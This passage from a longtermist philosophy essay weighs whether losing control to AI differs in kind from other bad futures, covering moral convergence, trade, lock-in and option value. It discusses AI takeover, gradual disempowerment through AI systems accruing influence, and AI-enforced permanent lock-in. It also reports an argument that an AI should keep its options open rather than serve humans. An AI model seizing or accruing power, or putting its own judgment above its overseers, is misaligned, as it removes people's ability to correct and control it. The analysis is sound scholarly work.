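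They also suggest comparing theories in pairs. The theory with no limits and the theory with only a ceiling both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so it makes sense to assume they agree about how bad it is. The two theories with ceilings treat good futures the same way, so it makes sense to assume they agree about those. In the table, this means multiplying the first column by 10,000 and leaving the others unchanged.

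The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. If the theories agree on the distance from extinction to the best future, the cautious option has an average value of 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. On the pairwise scale, the ambitious option is about ten times better than the cautious one. On the equal-variance scale, the two are nearly equal, with the cautious option slightly ahead.

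The value of comfortable disempowerment also depends on the scale. If humans around one star live as well as in Common-sense utopia, and AI systems make nothing good or bad with the rest, this future has the same welfare as Common-sense utopia. It is therefore worth 53 per cent of the best feasible future on the first scale and about 0.03 per cent on the pairwise scale. Whether losing control loses most of the value, and so counts as a catastrophe, can depend on how someone combines theories, even when everyone agrees on what the future would be like.

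Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, among options better than extinction, theories with no ceiling on value should usually have more influence, because more is at stake if they are true. But if a theory's influence is proportional to its stakes, there is always another theory with higher stakes. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as an ordinary one, 9 per cent sure that it is 1,000 times as good, and 0.9 per cent sure that it is 100,000 times as good. If the theories agree about how good an ordinary use is, they add 9, 90 and 900 to the expected ratio, so the least likely theory contributes the most. Forethought adds a theory on which the ratio is ten billion, and the series could go on for ever.

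Decision theorists call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous value settle a decision in this way. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up transitivity or be timid, passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. *Puzzles for Everyone* presents this paradox as a problem for every moral theory, not just utilitarianism.

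A theory that puts a ceiling on value is timid, in that a civilisation within a ten-millionth of the ceiling would have to turn down any improvement, however large, that carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Someone who finds timidity easier to accept than recklessness therefore has a reason to believe in a ceiling, and so to believe that welfare differs little between Common-sense utopia and comfortable disempowerment. Those who prefer recklessness need to consider what humans would do with billions of galaxies if they kept them.

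## Whether surviving civilisations end up alike

A near-best future may be a very small target, but people often hit small targets when they aim at them. If nearly every civilisation that keeps control of its own affairs eventually identifies the best future and builds it, nearly all human-run futures will be about equally valuable. Keeping control would then secure almost all the value that could be achieved. Disempowerment would differ in kind from other setbacks, unless AI systems would build the same future themselves.

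### Bostrom's attractors

In his e-mail to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". Forethought takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent. It compares the idea to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough goes into orbit or hits the ground, and one that stays far enough away escapes, but nothing stays suspended in between.

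In *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom (1997) sketched a reason to expect advanced civilisations to grow alike. Technology gives people more power and a better understanding of what their actions will do, so they become better at making the world fit their desires. They can also reshape those desires to fit their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want. For example, people who play golf for fun would have no reason to insist on golf if stimulating the brain's reward centres were more fun and did no harm. So if influential people share only a few highest-level desires, civilisation can end up in only a few states, which Bostrom called attractors.

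His list of candidates included maximal pleasure, whatever present humans on average want to want, deep religious experience, maximal reproduction, and annihilation. These are not equally good on any ordinary moral view. He also imagined two religions about equally likely to take over the world. The winner would use drugs and electrodes to keep its converts, then fill the cosmos with giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god. Civilisations could therefore converge on something that isn't worthwhile. Human-run futures are worth about the same only if they all end up in the same state, or in states of similar value.

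Convergence on the best future also has to be very likely before it makes disempowerment the main thing at stake. Suppose a human-run future is worth 1 if it converges on the best and 0 if it doesn't, and an AI-run future is worth 0. Let q be the probability that a human-run future converges, and p the probability of disempowerment. In the variance formula given earlier, the gap between human-run and AI-run futures contributes p(1 − p)q², and the differences among human-run futures contribute (1 − p)q(1 − q). The gap contributes more only if

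q > 1 / (1 + p)

When disempowerment has a probability of 20 per cent, q has to be above 83 per cent for the gap to account for more of the variance than the differences among human-run futures do. If q is 50 per cent, those differences account for five times as much of the variance as the gap does. The futures in this example form two clusters, as Dichotomy requires, but a future in the lower cluster is twice as likely to be run by humans as by AI.

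### Learning what is right

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Moral discoveries would redirect people only if they wanted to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting the good de dicto. Someone who fights poverty for this reason might switch causes if she came to believe that something else mattered more, whereas someone who fights it because she cares about poor people might carry on.

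People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Optimists can point to this agreement, but it doesn't require shared ultimate aims, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement may end once everyone has plenty and technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. A world of pure bliss could then be ideal to some people and nearly worthless to others.

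People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off together in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. Some present agreement comes from outside pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

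Past moral progress gives a little more support. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved in much of the world, and something might keep driving such improvements. But many of them happened because people who were suffering organised and spoke up for themselves. Chickens cannot do that, and humans kill about 200 million a day. Digital workers might not either, since developers could design them never to complain. People today also judge progress by values that the same history gave them. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might see the shift to small families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four.

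Superintelligent advisers could help people think through moral questions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the task. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations in which they reflected for millions of years. That would remove factual and logical errors, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people may not want such open-ended advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that endless reflection would persuade them to give their partner's interests no special weight.

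Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because the dictator would discover what was valuable and want to promote it. Forethought replies by imagining an immortal dictator who holds all power and faces no threat from rivals or evolutionary pressure. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If believing that something is good always motivates people to pursue it, the dictator might avoid hearing the arguments to keep their current aims. They could also commit their resources to those aims in advance, so that changing their mind later would make no difference.

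The example shows that convergence is not inevitable. It is less useful for judging how likely convergence would be in a world with many decision-makers, who could argue with each other and would find it harder to shut out unwelcome arguments.

The likelihood of convergence also depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, people everywhere could discover them, but might find them so strange that few would act on them. If there are none, what is right for each person may be whatever they would want after reflecting in the way they think best. People could then easily want to do what is right, but they would start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. On a fussy theory, a small disagreement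 could lose most of the value.

One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who want to do what is right, whatever it is, would converge after all. They would be uncertain which moral theory is true and would share what they knew. Theorems about rational agreement suggest that their probabilities for the different theories would then become more alike, and so would their plans for the future. The reader adds that this would happen whether or not the plans were good. People who care about particular things would not converge, since no amount of information will make someone who wants to help chickens agree with someone who wants to help cows.

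The standard theorem of this kind assumes that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, the ones they would hold before seeing any evidence. Forethought in effect denies this for ethics, because people differ over which intuitions to trust and how much weight to give simplicity. If people's priors did match, human-run futures would be more alike, but they might all share the same mistake.

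### Very rich people with a slight moral concern

A different argument for convergence requires people to care only a little about morality. It assumes that their preferences are quasilinear, which means that they fit the formula

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what someone spends on themselves, y is what they spend on moral aims, and U measures how well this spending satisfies their preferences. The function f levels off, because a tenth house adds less than the first. The function g rises in proportion to spending, or nearly so, because saving two lives seems about twice as good as saving one.

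For example, suppose f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million, with x and y in dollars. The next dollar this person spends on themselves adds 1/x, and the next dollar they spend on moral aims always adds a millionth. So they keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. With $500,000 they give nothing, with $10 million they give 90 per cent, and with $1 billion they give 99.9 per cent. Someone with a thousand times less moral concern would keep the first billion, but would still give away 99.9 per cent of a trillion.

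Advanced AI could make the people who run society millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. On this argument, nearly all of them would then spend nearly everything on moral aims. The only exceptions would be people with essentially no moral concern.

Billionaires don't yet behave this way. According to Forethought, they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return. Forethought rightly treats this as weak evidence, because a billionaire is still very poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy.

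A more serious problem is that some selfish wants never level off. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves or as many galaxies as possible. Adding a third term, h(z), for spending on such wants changes the result. If g and h both rise in a straight line, every spare dollar goes to whichever rises faster. Someone who wanted more copies of themselves even slightly more than they wanted to do good would spend none of their spare wealth on doing good, however rich they became.

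Other wants can be satisfied for each person individually but not for everyone together. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can be satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, most of them never will be.

Moral aims can also be sincere but mistaken. A believer who cares most about honouring a god might fill many galaxies with temples. The formula predicts that very rich people will spend most of their wealth on whichever of their desires has no limit, but it gives no reason to think they will all want the same thing or that what they want will be good.

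Altruists who care about future generations have a reason to save more and to have more children, so over time people with their values could own most of the world's resources. But a patient miser would have the same advantage, and the most important decisions may come before patient people have built up much wealth.

A near-best future might also come about without anyone aiming at the good. Butchers and bakers feed a city by looking after their own interests, and people seeking the best lives for themselves might similarly create such a future. Forethought thinks this could work if happiness is all that matters and people recognise the best experiences when they have them. But the best experiences may require minds so unlike ours that nobody alive today could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest would then give people no reason to create those minds, and it might lead them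 to create digital servants with bad lives.

### Trade between people who disagree

Even if only some people come to want what is actually best, they may be able to bargain for it. Forethought thinks this is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. In its example, most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wants.

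Even a small minority could do this. Suppose the utilitarians own 1 per cent of every galaxy. They could trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy. The majority would gain something it wants without giving up anything it values, and the utilitarians' share of the reachable resources would rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Groups can also gain from trade when they value different places or times, or when one thing can satisfy them both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could help find such deals and enforce contracts between parties who don't trust each other.

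Trade achieves much less when several groups want things whose value grows in proportion to resources and each has its own very specific idea of the best use. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have almost nothing to offer each other, and each would gain more from bargaining with environmentalists. If the correct moral view is one of this kind, the future's value depends mainly on how much its followers own before any trade.

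Few people today have unlimited wants, and altruists are unusually likely to have them. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were altruistic in the relevant way, altruists would still own only about 1 per cent of the resources held by people with unlimited wants, assuming everyone owned equal amounts.

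Threats could destroy much of the benefit of trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. He is worse off whether he agrees or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat.

Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous if suffering takes few resources to produce or counts for more than happiness. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to producing good, and the other 1 per cent to carrying out threats that do 100 times as much harm per unit of resources as the rest does good. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The table gives Forethought's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which kind of moral view is correct.

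| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads added jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads added jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads added separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worth nothing or less | Likely |
| No ceiling, bads not much weightier | Unlikely, unless one thing can satisfy several groups | Unlikely, with the same exception |
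| No ceiling, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless one thing can satisfy several groups |

Concentrated power is the other main danger. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct view. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, the chance that at least one held it would be about 1 per cent, whereas among ten thousand rulers at least one almost certainly would. Majority rule could also prevent good trades, because a majority might ban something it slightly dislikes even though a minority values it enormously.

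The timing of a bargain also matters, because a compromise over the galaxies might be easier to reach before people are very rich. In the quasilinear formula, people who are not yet rich care most about goods whose value levels off, so a deal that promises them comfortable lives may give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they have all the comfort they need, and each wants more resources without limit.

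In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After encountering some of these arguments, he raised the figure to nearly 10 per cent, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. That estimate leaves some chance that surviving civilisations will do very well, but far less than the near-certainty that Bostrom's idea requires.

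### Dividing the galaxies

If groups neither converge nor trade, they may divide up space and each use their own part as they like. Forethought considers this a general problem for Dichotomy. Suppose extremity of the best is true, so that only the best use of resources is worth much. The future's value then depends on the share of resources held by groups that use them in the best way, with a 30 per cent share making it worth about 0.3 and a 60 per cent share about 0.6. The same applies if most civilisations are drawn towards the best future but some are not. Individuals can also divide their own resources, spending part on themselves, part on what is good and part on what they wrongly believe to be good.

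People could try to change each group's share of the galaxies. Helping a group with better values to own 31 per cent of them instead of 30 would raise the value of the future from 0.30 to 0.31. That would be an enormous gain in absolute terms, but nobody would call it preventing an existential catastrophe.

The reader who made the argument about rational agreement doubts this too. If there were a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones would average out, and the total would be about the same in almost every future. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most.

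The averaging works as the reader describes if the groups are independent. Suppose each of n equal groups has a 10 per cent chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise wastes them. The future is worth 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 divided by the square root of n. With one group, the future is worth either 0 or 1, but with a million it is almost certain to be worth between 0.099 and 0.101.

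But even a predictable average can be changed. Turning one of the million groups from useless to perfect would add only a millionth to the total. Raising every group's chance of using its resources well from 10 to 11 per cent would raise the total to about 0.11, which is worth as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 88 per cent. A change before the groups separated could have that effect, for example a change in what people commonly believed or in how companies trained the AI advisers that everyone used. With such shared influences, the groups would not be independent, so the total would be less predictable than the calculation suggests.

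Another commenter thinks nearly all the value will depend on whether humanity reflects thoroughly on its future, and on what share of resources people then use as that reflection recommends. On this view, even excellent reflection might guide the use of only a small part of the universe's resources.

Humans and AI systems might also divide the galaxies between them. The value of the future would then change gradually with humanity's share instead of falling into one of two clusters.

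### Reasons to expect something in between

In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, Pešut disagrees with a story common on the forum LessWrong, in which a very powerful AI soon arrives and either kills everyone or creates something close to utopia. Pešut expects the future to look more like the present, which is a compromise between many people and organisations.

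The essay gives several reasons for this in a self-described quick and dirty list. AI systems may become powerful gradually, so that weaker ones change the world and make it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Their abilities may also remain uneven, so that systems that are superhuman at mathematics and science are not superhuman in other ways. Pešut thinks alignment may well be fairly easy, but doubts that humanity will use aligned AI to pursue very ambitious moral ideals. One such ideal is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Pešut also expects trading with AI systems to be much easier than people often suppose.

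Gradual progress and uneven abilities make a sudden takeover less likely, but a future without a takeover could still end up near the top or the bottom of the scale. The doubt about ambitious ideals comes closer to supporting intermediate outcomes, since humanity is unlikely to reach the best future if it never tries to find it.

Whether such a future counts as intermediate also depends on whether value has a low ceiling. So even if Pešut is right about how people and AI systems will share power, that alone doesn't establish where most futures lie on the scale.

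### Whether AI systems would converge too

Convergence makes disempowerment a catastrophe of its own kind only if humans converge and AI systems do not. MacAskill points out that a society run by AI systems could also reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

Forethought finds it fairly implausible that humans would converge with each other under good conditions while AI systems and aliens would not. If the best future is a very small target, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead everyone to it. People may also drift further apart as they change themselves into very different forms and take advice from AI systems with different training. Convergence would therefore need a cause outside human nature, such as the strength of the arguments for the correct view, or a quality of good experiences that shows whoever has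 them that they are good. Such causes could influence AI systems too, so Forethought expects either hardly any convergence or convergence that includes many humans, AI systems and aliens.

This is a problem for anyone who uses Bostrom's idea to set disempowerment apart. Human-run futures differ widely in value unless civilisations converge, and if convergence is broad, the upper cluster would include some AI-run futures as well as the good human-run ones. A defender could answer that good conditions include never having lost control to a system with bad aims. An AI that seized power might, like the immortal dictator, understand the best moral arguments but not be moved by them. That is plausible, but it is an argument about what kind of AI would seize power, and it would apply equally to a human who did.

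Forethought also thinks people should act mainly as if convergence were broad, because their actions would achieve more if it were. In its example without convergence, someone has so little power that the future is on course to be, by their own standards, a hundred-millionth as good as if they ruled everything. Becoming a hundred times more powerful would raise that to about a millionth. With broad convergence, where a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of the possible value, they could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. But survival in such a world mostly means avoiding extinction, since AI systems that took over might themselves come to share the right values.

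The quasilinear argument was meant to show that humans would act morally once they were rich, but it gives a different result for AI systems of the kind Nesov imagines, which care only slightly about humans. The value these systems place on human welfare would level off, like f(x), while the value they place on their own ends would keep rising, like g(y). The formula therefore predicts that humans would be comfortable but disempowered, however rich the systems became.

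Trade among AI systems would work best if they had many different values. But a million copies of one system may hold only one view of what is good, so a world full of AI systems could have as little moral variety as a dictatorship. Humans could also trade with AI systems, giving up distant galaxies they hardly care about in return for security on Earth. For this, humans would need to own something the AI systems could not take, or the AI systems would need some reason to respect what humans owned.

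## Which differences between futures last

Disempowerment might deserve its own category because it is permanent, while the flaws in a human-run future fade. Suppose a flaw makes each year 5 per cent worse for 10,000 years and then disappears. In a civilisation that lasts a billion years, it would reduce total value by half a millionth. If every flaw in a human-run future were like this, human-run futures would differ very little in long-run value, and permanent loss of control might account for nearly all the value that could be lost.

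### If everything else washes out

Forethought calls it persistence scepticism to believe that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, and that only the extinction of human-originating civilisation has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, which they call Max-PS: maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. AI systems that took over would probably continue such a civilisation even if they killed everyone. Max-PS therefore gives no reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord treats as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

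A persistence sceptic who counts AI takeover as a lasting loss has to believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one and stay worse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sees no strong reason for a sceptic to be confident about that while calling it hopeless to compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony. Both comparisons are about how an event this century would affect the quality of civilisation far into the future.

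A sceptic could answer that human societies keep changing but human nature always returns them to the same average value, while AI societies would return to a lower average. MacAskill replies to a similar thought that human-run futures vary dramatically in value. That doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because societies can vary a great deal from one century to the next and still have the same long-run average. The main weakness of the sceptic's argument is that it requires human nature to stay much the same for a billion years, even though people would be able to redesign their children and themselves.

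Extinction may also matter less than the sceptic supposes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, aliens might still settle our part of the universe. If each of these chances is 50 per cent, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less than if nobody could replace us, assuming the replacements would do as well as we would.

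### How AI could fix a society's aims

The main reply to persistence scepticism is that civilisation may soon enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Forethought considers such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in if its long-run outcome was once uncertain but far fewer outcomes now have any real chance. The feature can still change, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The definition also covers rulers who could change course at any time but almost certainly never will, which MacAskill regards as a central case. Permanent AI rule would probably be like this, since the AI systems could hand back power at any time.

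Almost nothing in history has lasted, but MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and always stops with the ball in one slot. Rulers have lost their hold on the future because they died and could neither choose their successors' values nor build institutions to reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all three limits.

Forethought describes how a power that dominated the world could keep a constitution in force for ever. The regime would train an AI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It would give this AI authority over police and military machines, and store copies in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. The working copies would change as they learned, so the regime would periodically reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to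 summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such institutions could last for millions or even trillions of years, according to Matthew van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter *Future Matters*. For this to happen, a significant fraction of the world's powers would have to agree to set them up and give them the means to defend themselves. Rival countries could also make a binding treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would obey it.

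The procedure works equally well for AI systems that have seized power, a human dictator or an elected government. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime could design its citizens to approve of it and would then not need to watch them.

Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances the same way, a free society that chose the values of all its new minds might end moral progress without meaning to.

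### Stars that are hard to capture

Space settlement could make a division of power permanent even if no one ruled everywhere. Forethought thinks that, once technology has matured, a group may be able to defend a star system against an attacker with far more resources. The attacker would have to hit precise targets from light years away, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever first took a star system could then keep it until they chose to trade it or give it away.

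The rules for the first allocation would therefore matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks the allocation could come soon after advanced AI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

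Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers learned how to beat them, so the argument depends on whether defenders would still have the advantage once there were no new weapons left to invent. Nobody can test that today. If they would, the advantage could protect humans too. People who held a few hundred stars might be able to keep AI systems out, but they could never take a larger share by force.

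### From ten years to for ever

A lock-in can begin before anyone has the means to make it permanent. In an example from MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), the leaders of a new world government can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay in power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

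How well this works depends on the risk at each stage. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power at every stage, they have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through 27 stages, which would take more than a billion years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. By contrast, a steady risk of 10 per cent per decade would leave them only a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300 years.

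MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach "escape velocity", where influence lasts long enough to be extended again and again. The framers of the US Constitution might even have done so, if the United States builds superintelligence first and then bases AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles. Gradual disempowerment could follow the same pattern, with AI systems using a little influence over policy to gain a little more.

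MacAskill, of Forethought, expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is his own judgement and does not come from a model. But most of the mechanisms that would let AI systems keep power for ever would also let people do so, which supports the idea that AI takeover is only one of several lasting changes.

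### How a lock-in could fail

An AI that enforces a constitution will keep learning, which could change both how it pursues its goal and what it takes the goal to mean. Suppose the constitution protects "persons", and its founders had only humans in mind. Centuries later, the AI discovers that some digital minds feel pain. Reloading the original copy of the AI doesn't settle whether these minds are persons, because someone would have to tell it about them, and then it would be learning too. Over a million years, thousands of such rulings could take a society far from what its founders intended, even if the wording of the goal never changed.

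This kind of drift doesn't necessarily erase the founders' influence. If a liberal constitution and a theocratic one both drift but end up in different places, the original choice made a lasting difference. The choice would stop mattering if both societies ended up in the same place, or if each drifted so far that its starting point no longer helped predict where it ended up.

Chance could also end a lock-in. Rational agents sometimes have good reason to act at random, for example to stop an opponent from predicting them. An AI that ruled for long enough might by chance do something that ended its rule. For a lock-in to have at least even odds of lasting a billion years, its chance of ending each year has to be at most about seven in ten billion.

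That is a demanding standard, but an AI could limit its random choices to actions that left its rule secure. Copies of the AI could also correct each other. If five copies vote on every decision and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. This assumes that their errors are independent, which would not be true of errors caused by a flaw they had all inherited from the original.

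If these objections imply that human-run lock-ins will fade, they also imply that an AI's goals could drift. The future it ran might then become much better or much worse. But humans might by then be too weak to regain power, so their disempowerment could be permanent even if the loss of value was not.

### Keeping the power to repair

Permanence also matters because people can repair a mediocre future only if they still control it. This argument rests on option value, the value of being able to decide later, when you know more. It is the strongest case for giving disempowerment a special status without claiming that it is bad in a special way. Christiano reasoned similarly when he preferred aligned AI even to an AI that was probably a good successor.

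Suppose a human-run future and an AI-run future both start out worth 10, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Humans have a 50 per cent chance of eventually raising theirs to 90, while the AI-run one will stay at 10. The human-run future is then worth 50 in expectation, so losing control lowers expected value by 40 points, even though both futures start out equally good. If humans had only a 5 per cent chance of raising theirs to 90, the loss would be 4 points.

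But humans can lose the power to repair their future without losing control to AI. A dictator might have AI enforce a constitution for ever. Forethought also imagines religious zealots who alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith. If such people held power indefinitely, humans would still direct civilisation, but they would never correct their mistakes.

Some people consider this more likely than failing to control AI. van der Merwe and Stafforini quote the journalist Kelsey Piper's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which says that most longtermists who work on AI safety worry that humans will fail to give AI systems the goals they want. On Piper's reading, MacAskill thinks it substantially more likely that humans will know how to set those goals but will base them on parochial twenty-first-century values. Successful alignment would then make the mistake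 permanent.

Including human-run lock-ins lowers the average value of human control, and so reduces the loss from an AI takeover. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of AI takeover, a 30 per cent chance of a human-run lock-in and a 50 per cent chance of an open future, in which humans keep both control and the power to correct mistakes. The first two outcomes are each worth 10 points and an open future is worth 50. Human control is then worth 35 points on average, so a takeover loses 25 points, compared with 40 if every human-run future were open. Ruling out AI takeover would raise expected value by 5 points, while turning every human-run lock-in into an open future would raise it by 12. If human-run lock-ins had only a 5 per cent chance and open futures had 75 per cent, the gains would be 7.5 and 2, and preventing takeover would matter more.

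An AI civilisation might also be able to correct its mistakes. Someone in a forum discussion argued that a philosophically competent AI should have its own moral uncertainty and try to keep its options open instead of blindly serving humans. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, finds the argument interesting but suspects it treats AI systems as natural agents. He isn't sure why the key functions couldn't be kept more separate.

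If an AI of that kind took power, civilisation could still correct its mistakes, even though humans no longer could. If the AI-run future in the first example has a 20 per cent chance of rising to 90, its expected value is 26, so losing control lowers the value of the future by 24 points instead of 40. The case for human control then depends on humans being more likely than the AI to improve the future.

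Keeping options open is also risky, because people who can repair a society can also ruin it. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in your values might seem reckless if fascists could take over later. Suppose a society is already worth 60, and later generations are equally likely to raise that to 90 or lower it to 10. Leaving its future open is worth 50 on average, so locking in the current state would be better. Option value is greatest when the starting point is poor and people are good at learning from their mistakes.

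### Whether most lock-ins are catastrophes

Many people would already call a permanent human dictatorship an existential catastrophe. If most harmful lock-ins were that bad, someone could accept that values and institutions have lasting effects and still focus on preventing catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Ord on the idea of an existential eucatastrophe, proposed a version of this view in reply to MacAskill and Assadi.

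Cotton-Barratt finds their strong form of Dichotomy implausible and guesses that Bostrom would not have supported it. His weaker form is about things that could be locked in with predictable long-term effects and that would move us away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we would have had without any such lock-in, and so would be existential catastrophes. He has more intuitive sympathy for this claim but does not argue for it in detail. He allows exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

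The 10 per cent is relative to worlds without a lock-in, which may fall far short of the best. If those worlds would achieve a tenth of the best feasible value, a lock-in is a catastrophe by this test only if it leaves less than 1 per cent of the best. A lock-in that held civilisation at 2 per cent for ever would not count as one, because it would keep a fifth of the value otherwise expected.

The earlier model, which multiplies five random factors between 0 and 1, also gives little support to the claim. Suppose a lock-in fixes one factor at a random level and leaves the other four open. The factor would have averaged 0.5, so the lock-in removes more than 90 per cent of the expected value only if it fixes the factor below 0.05. Among lock-ins that make things worse than average, only one in ten is that harmful. If a lock-in fixes all five factors at random, the share rises to about 43 per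 cent, still less than half.

The result would be different if societies that stayed open usually got nearly everything right. A society that scored 0.9 on all five factors would achieve 0.59, and a lock-in that held every factor at 0.5 would achieve only 0.03, about 5 per cent as much. Cotton-Barratt's claim is therefore most plausible for lock-ins that affect nearly every part of life, such as an AI-enforced constitution written by ideologues. It is much less plausible for the division of space. If only one group uses its stars well, cutting its share from 60 per cent to 30 still leaves half the value.

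Even if the weaker form of Dichotomy is true, it doesn't make disempowerment a catastrophe of its own kind, because the same test applies to human-run and AI-run futures. A human dictatorship that kept 5 per cent of the value would be an existential catastrophe. If Christiano's rough guess is right and an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value, losing control to that AI would not be one.

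## Avoiding catastrophe as a rule for action

A category can be a good guide to action even if value doesn't change sharply at its boundary. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 29, but a limit of 30 still saves lives, because drivers can remember it and police can enforce it. Similarly, someone might think that the value of the future varies continuously and still concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe.

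### A rule of thumb and a precise claim

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter, more precise version of their own, on which any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by how often it leads people to good decisions, compared with other rules they might reasonably have adopted. He gives the name "strong Maxipok" to the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should follow Maxipok. That claim can be false, and he has argued against it himself because other rules may work better.

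The precise version of Maxipok is a claim about which actions exist. Showing that some excellent action does little to prevent catastrophe doesn't tell anyone how to find such actions. Forethought suggests some, but Cotton-Barratt objects that it never argues that people looking for them would do better than people following Maxipok.

A simple model shows how much the two versions can differ. Suppose someone chooses from a long list of actions whose existential and trajectory impacts are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. On average, the action with the greatest total impact has only about 71 per cent of the greatest existential impact on the list, so the precise version fails. But trajectory impact may be very hard to estimate. If estimates of it correlate at only 0.3 with the truth, someone who considers existential impact alone still achieves about 96 per cent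 of the total impact they could achieve by considering both.

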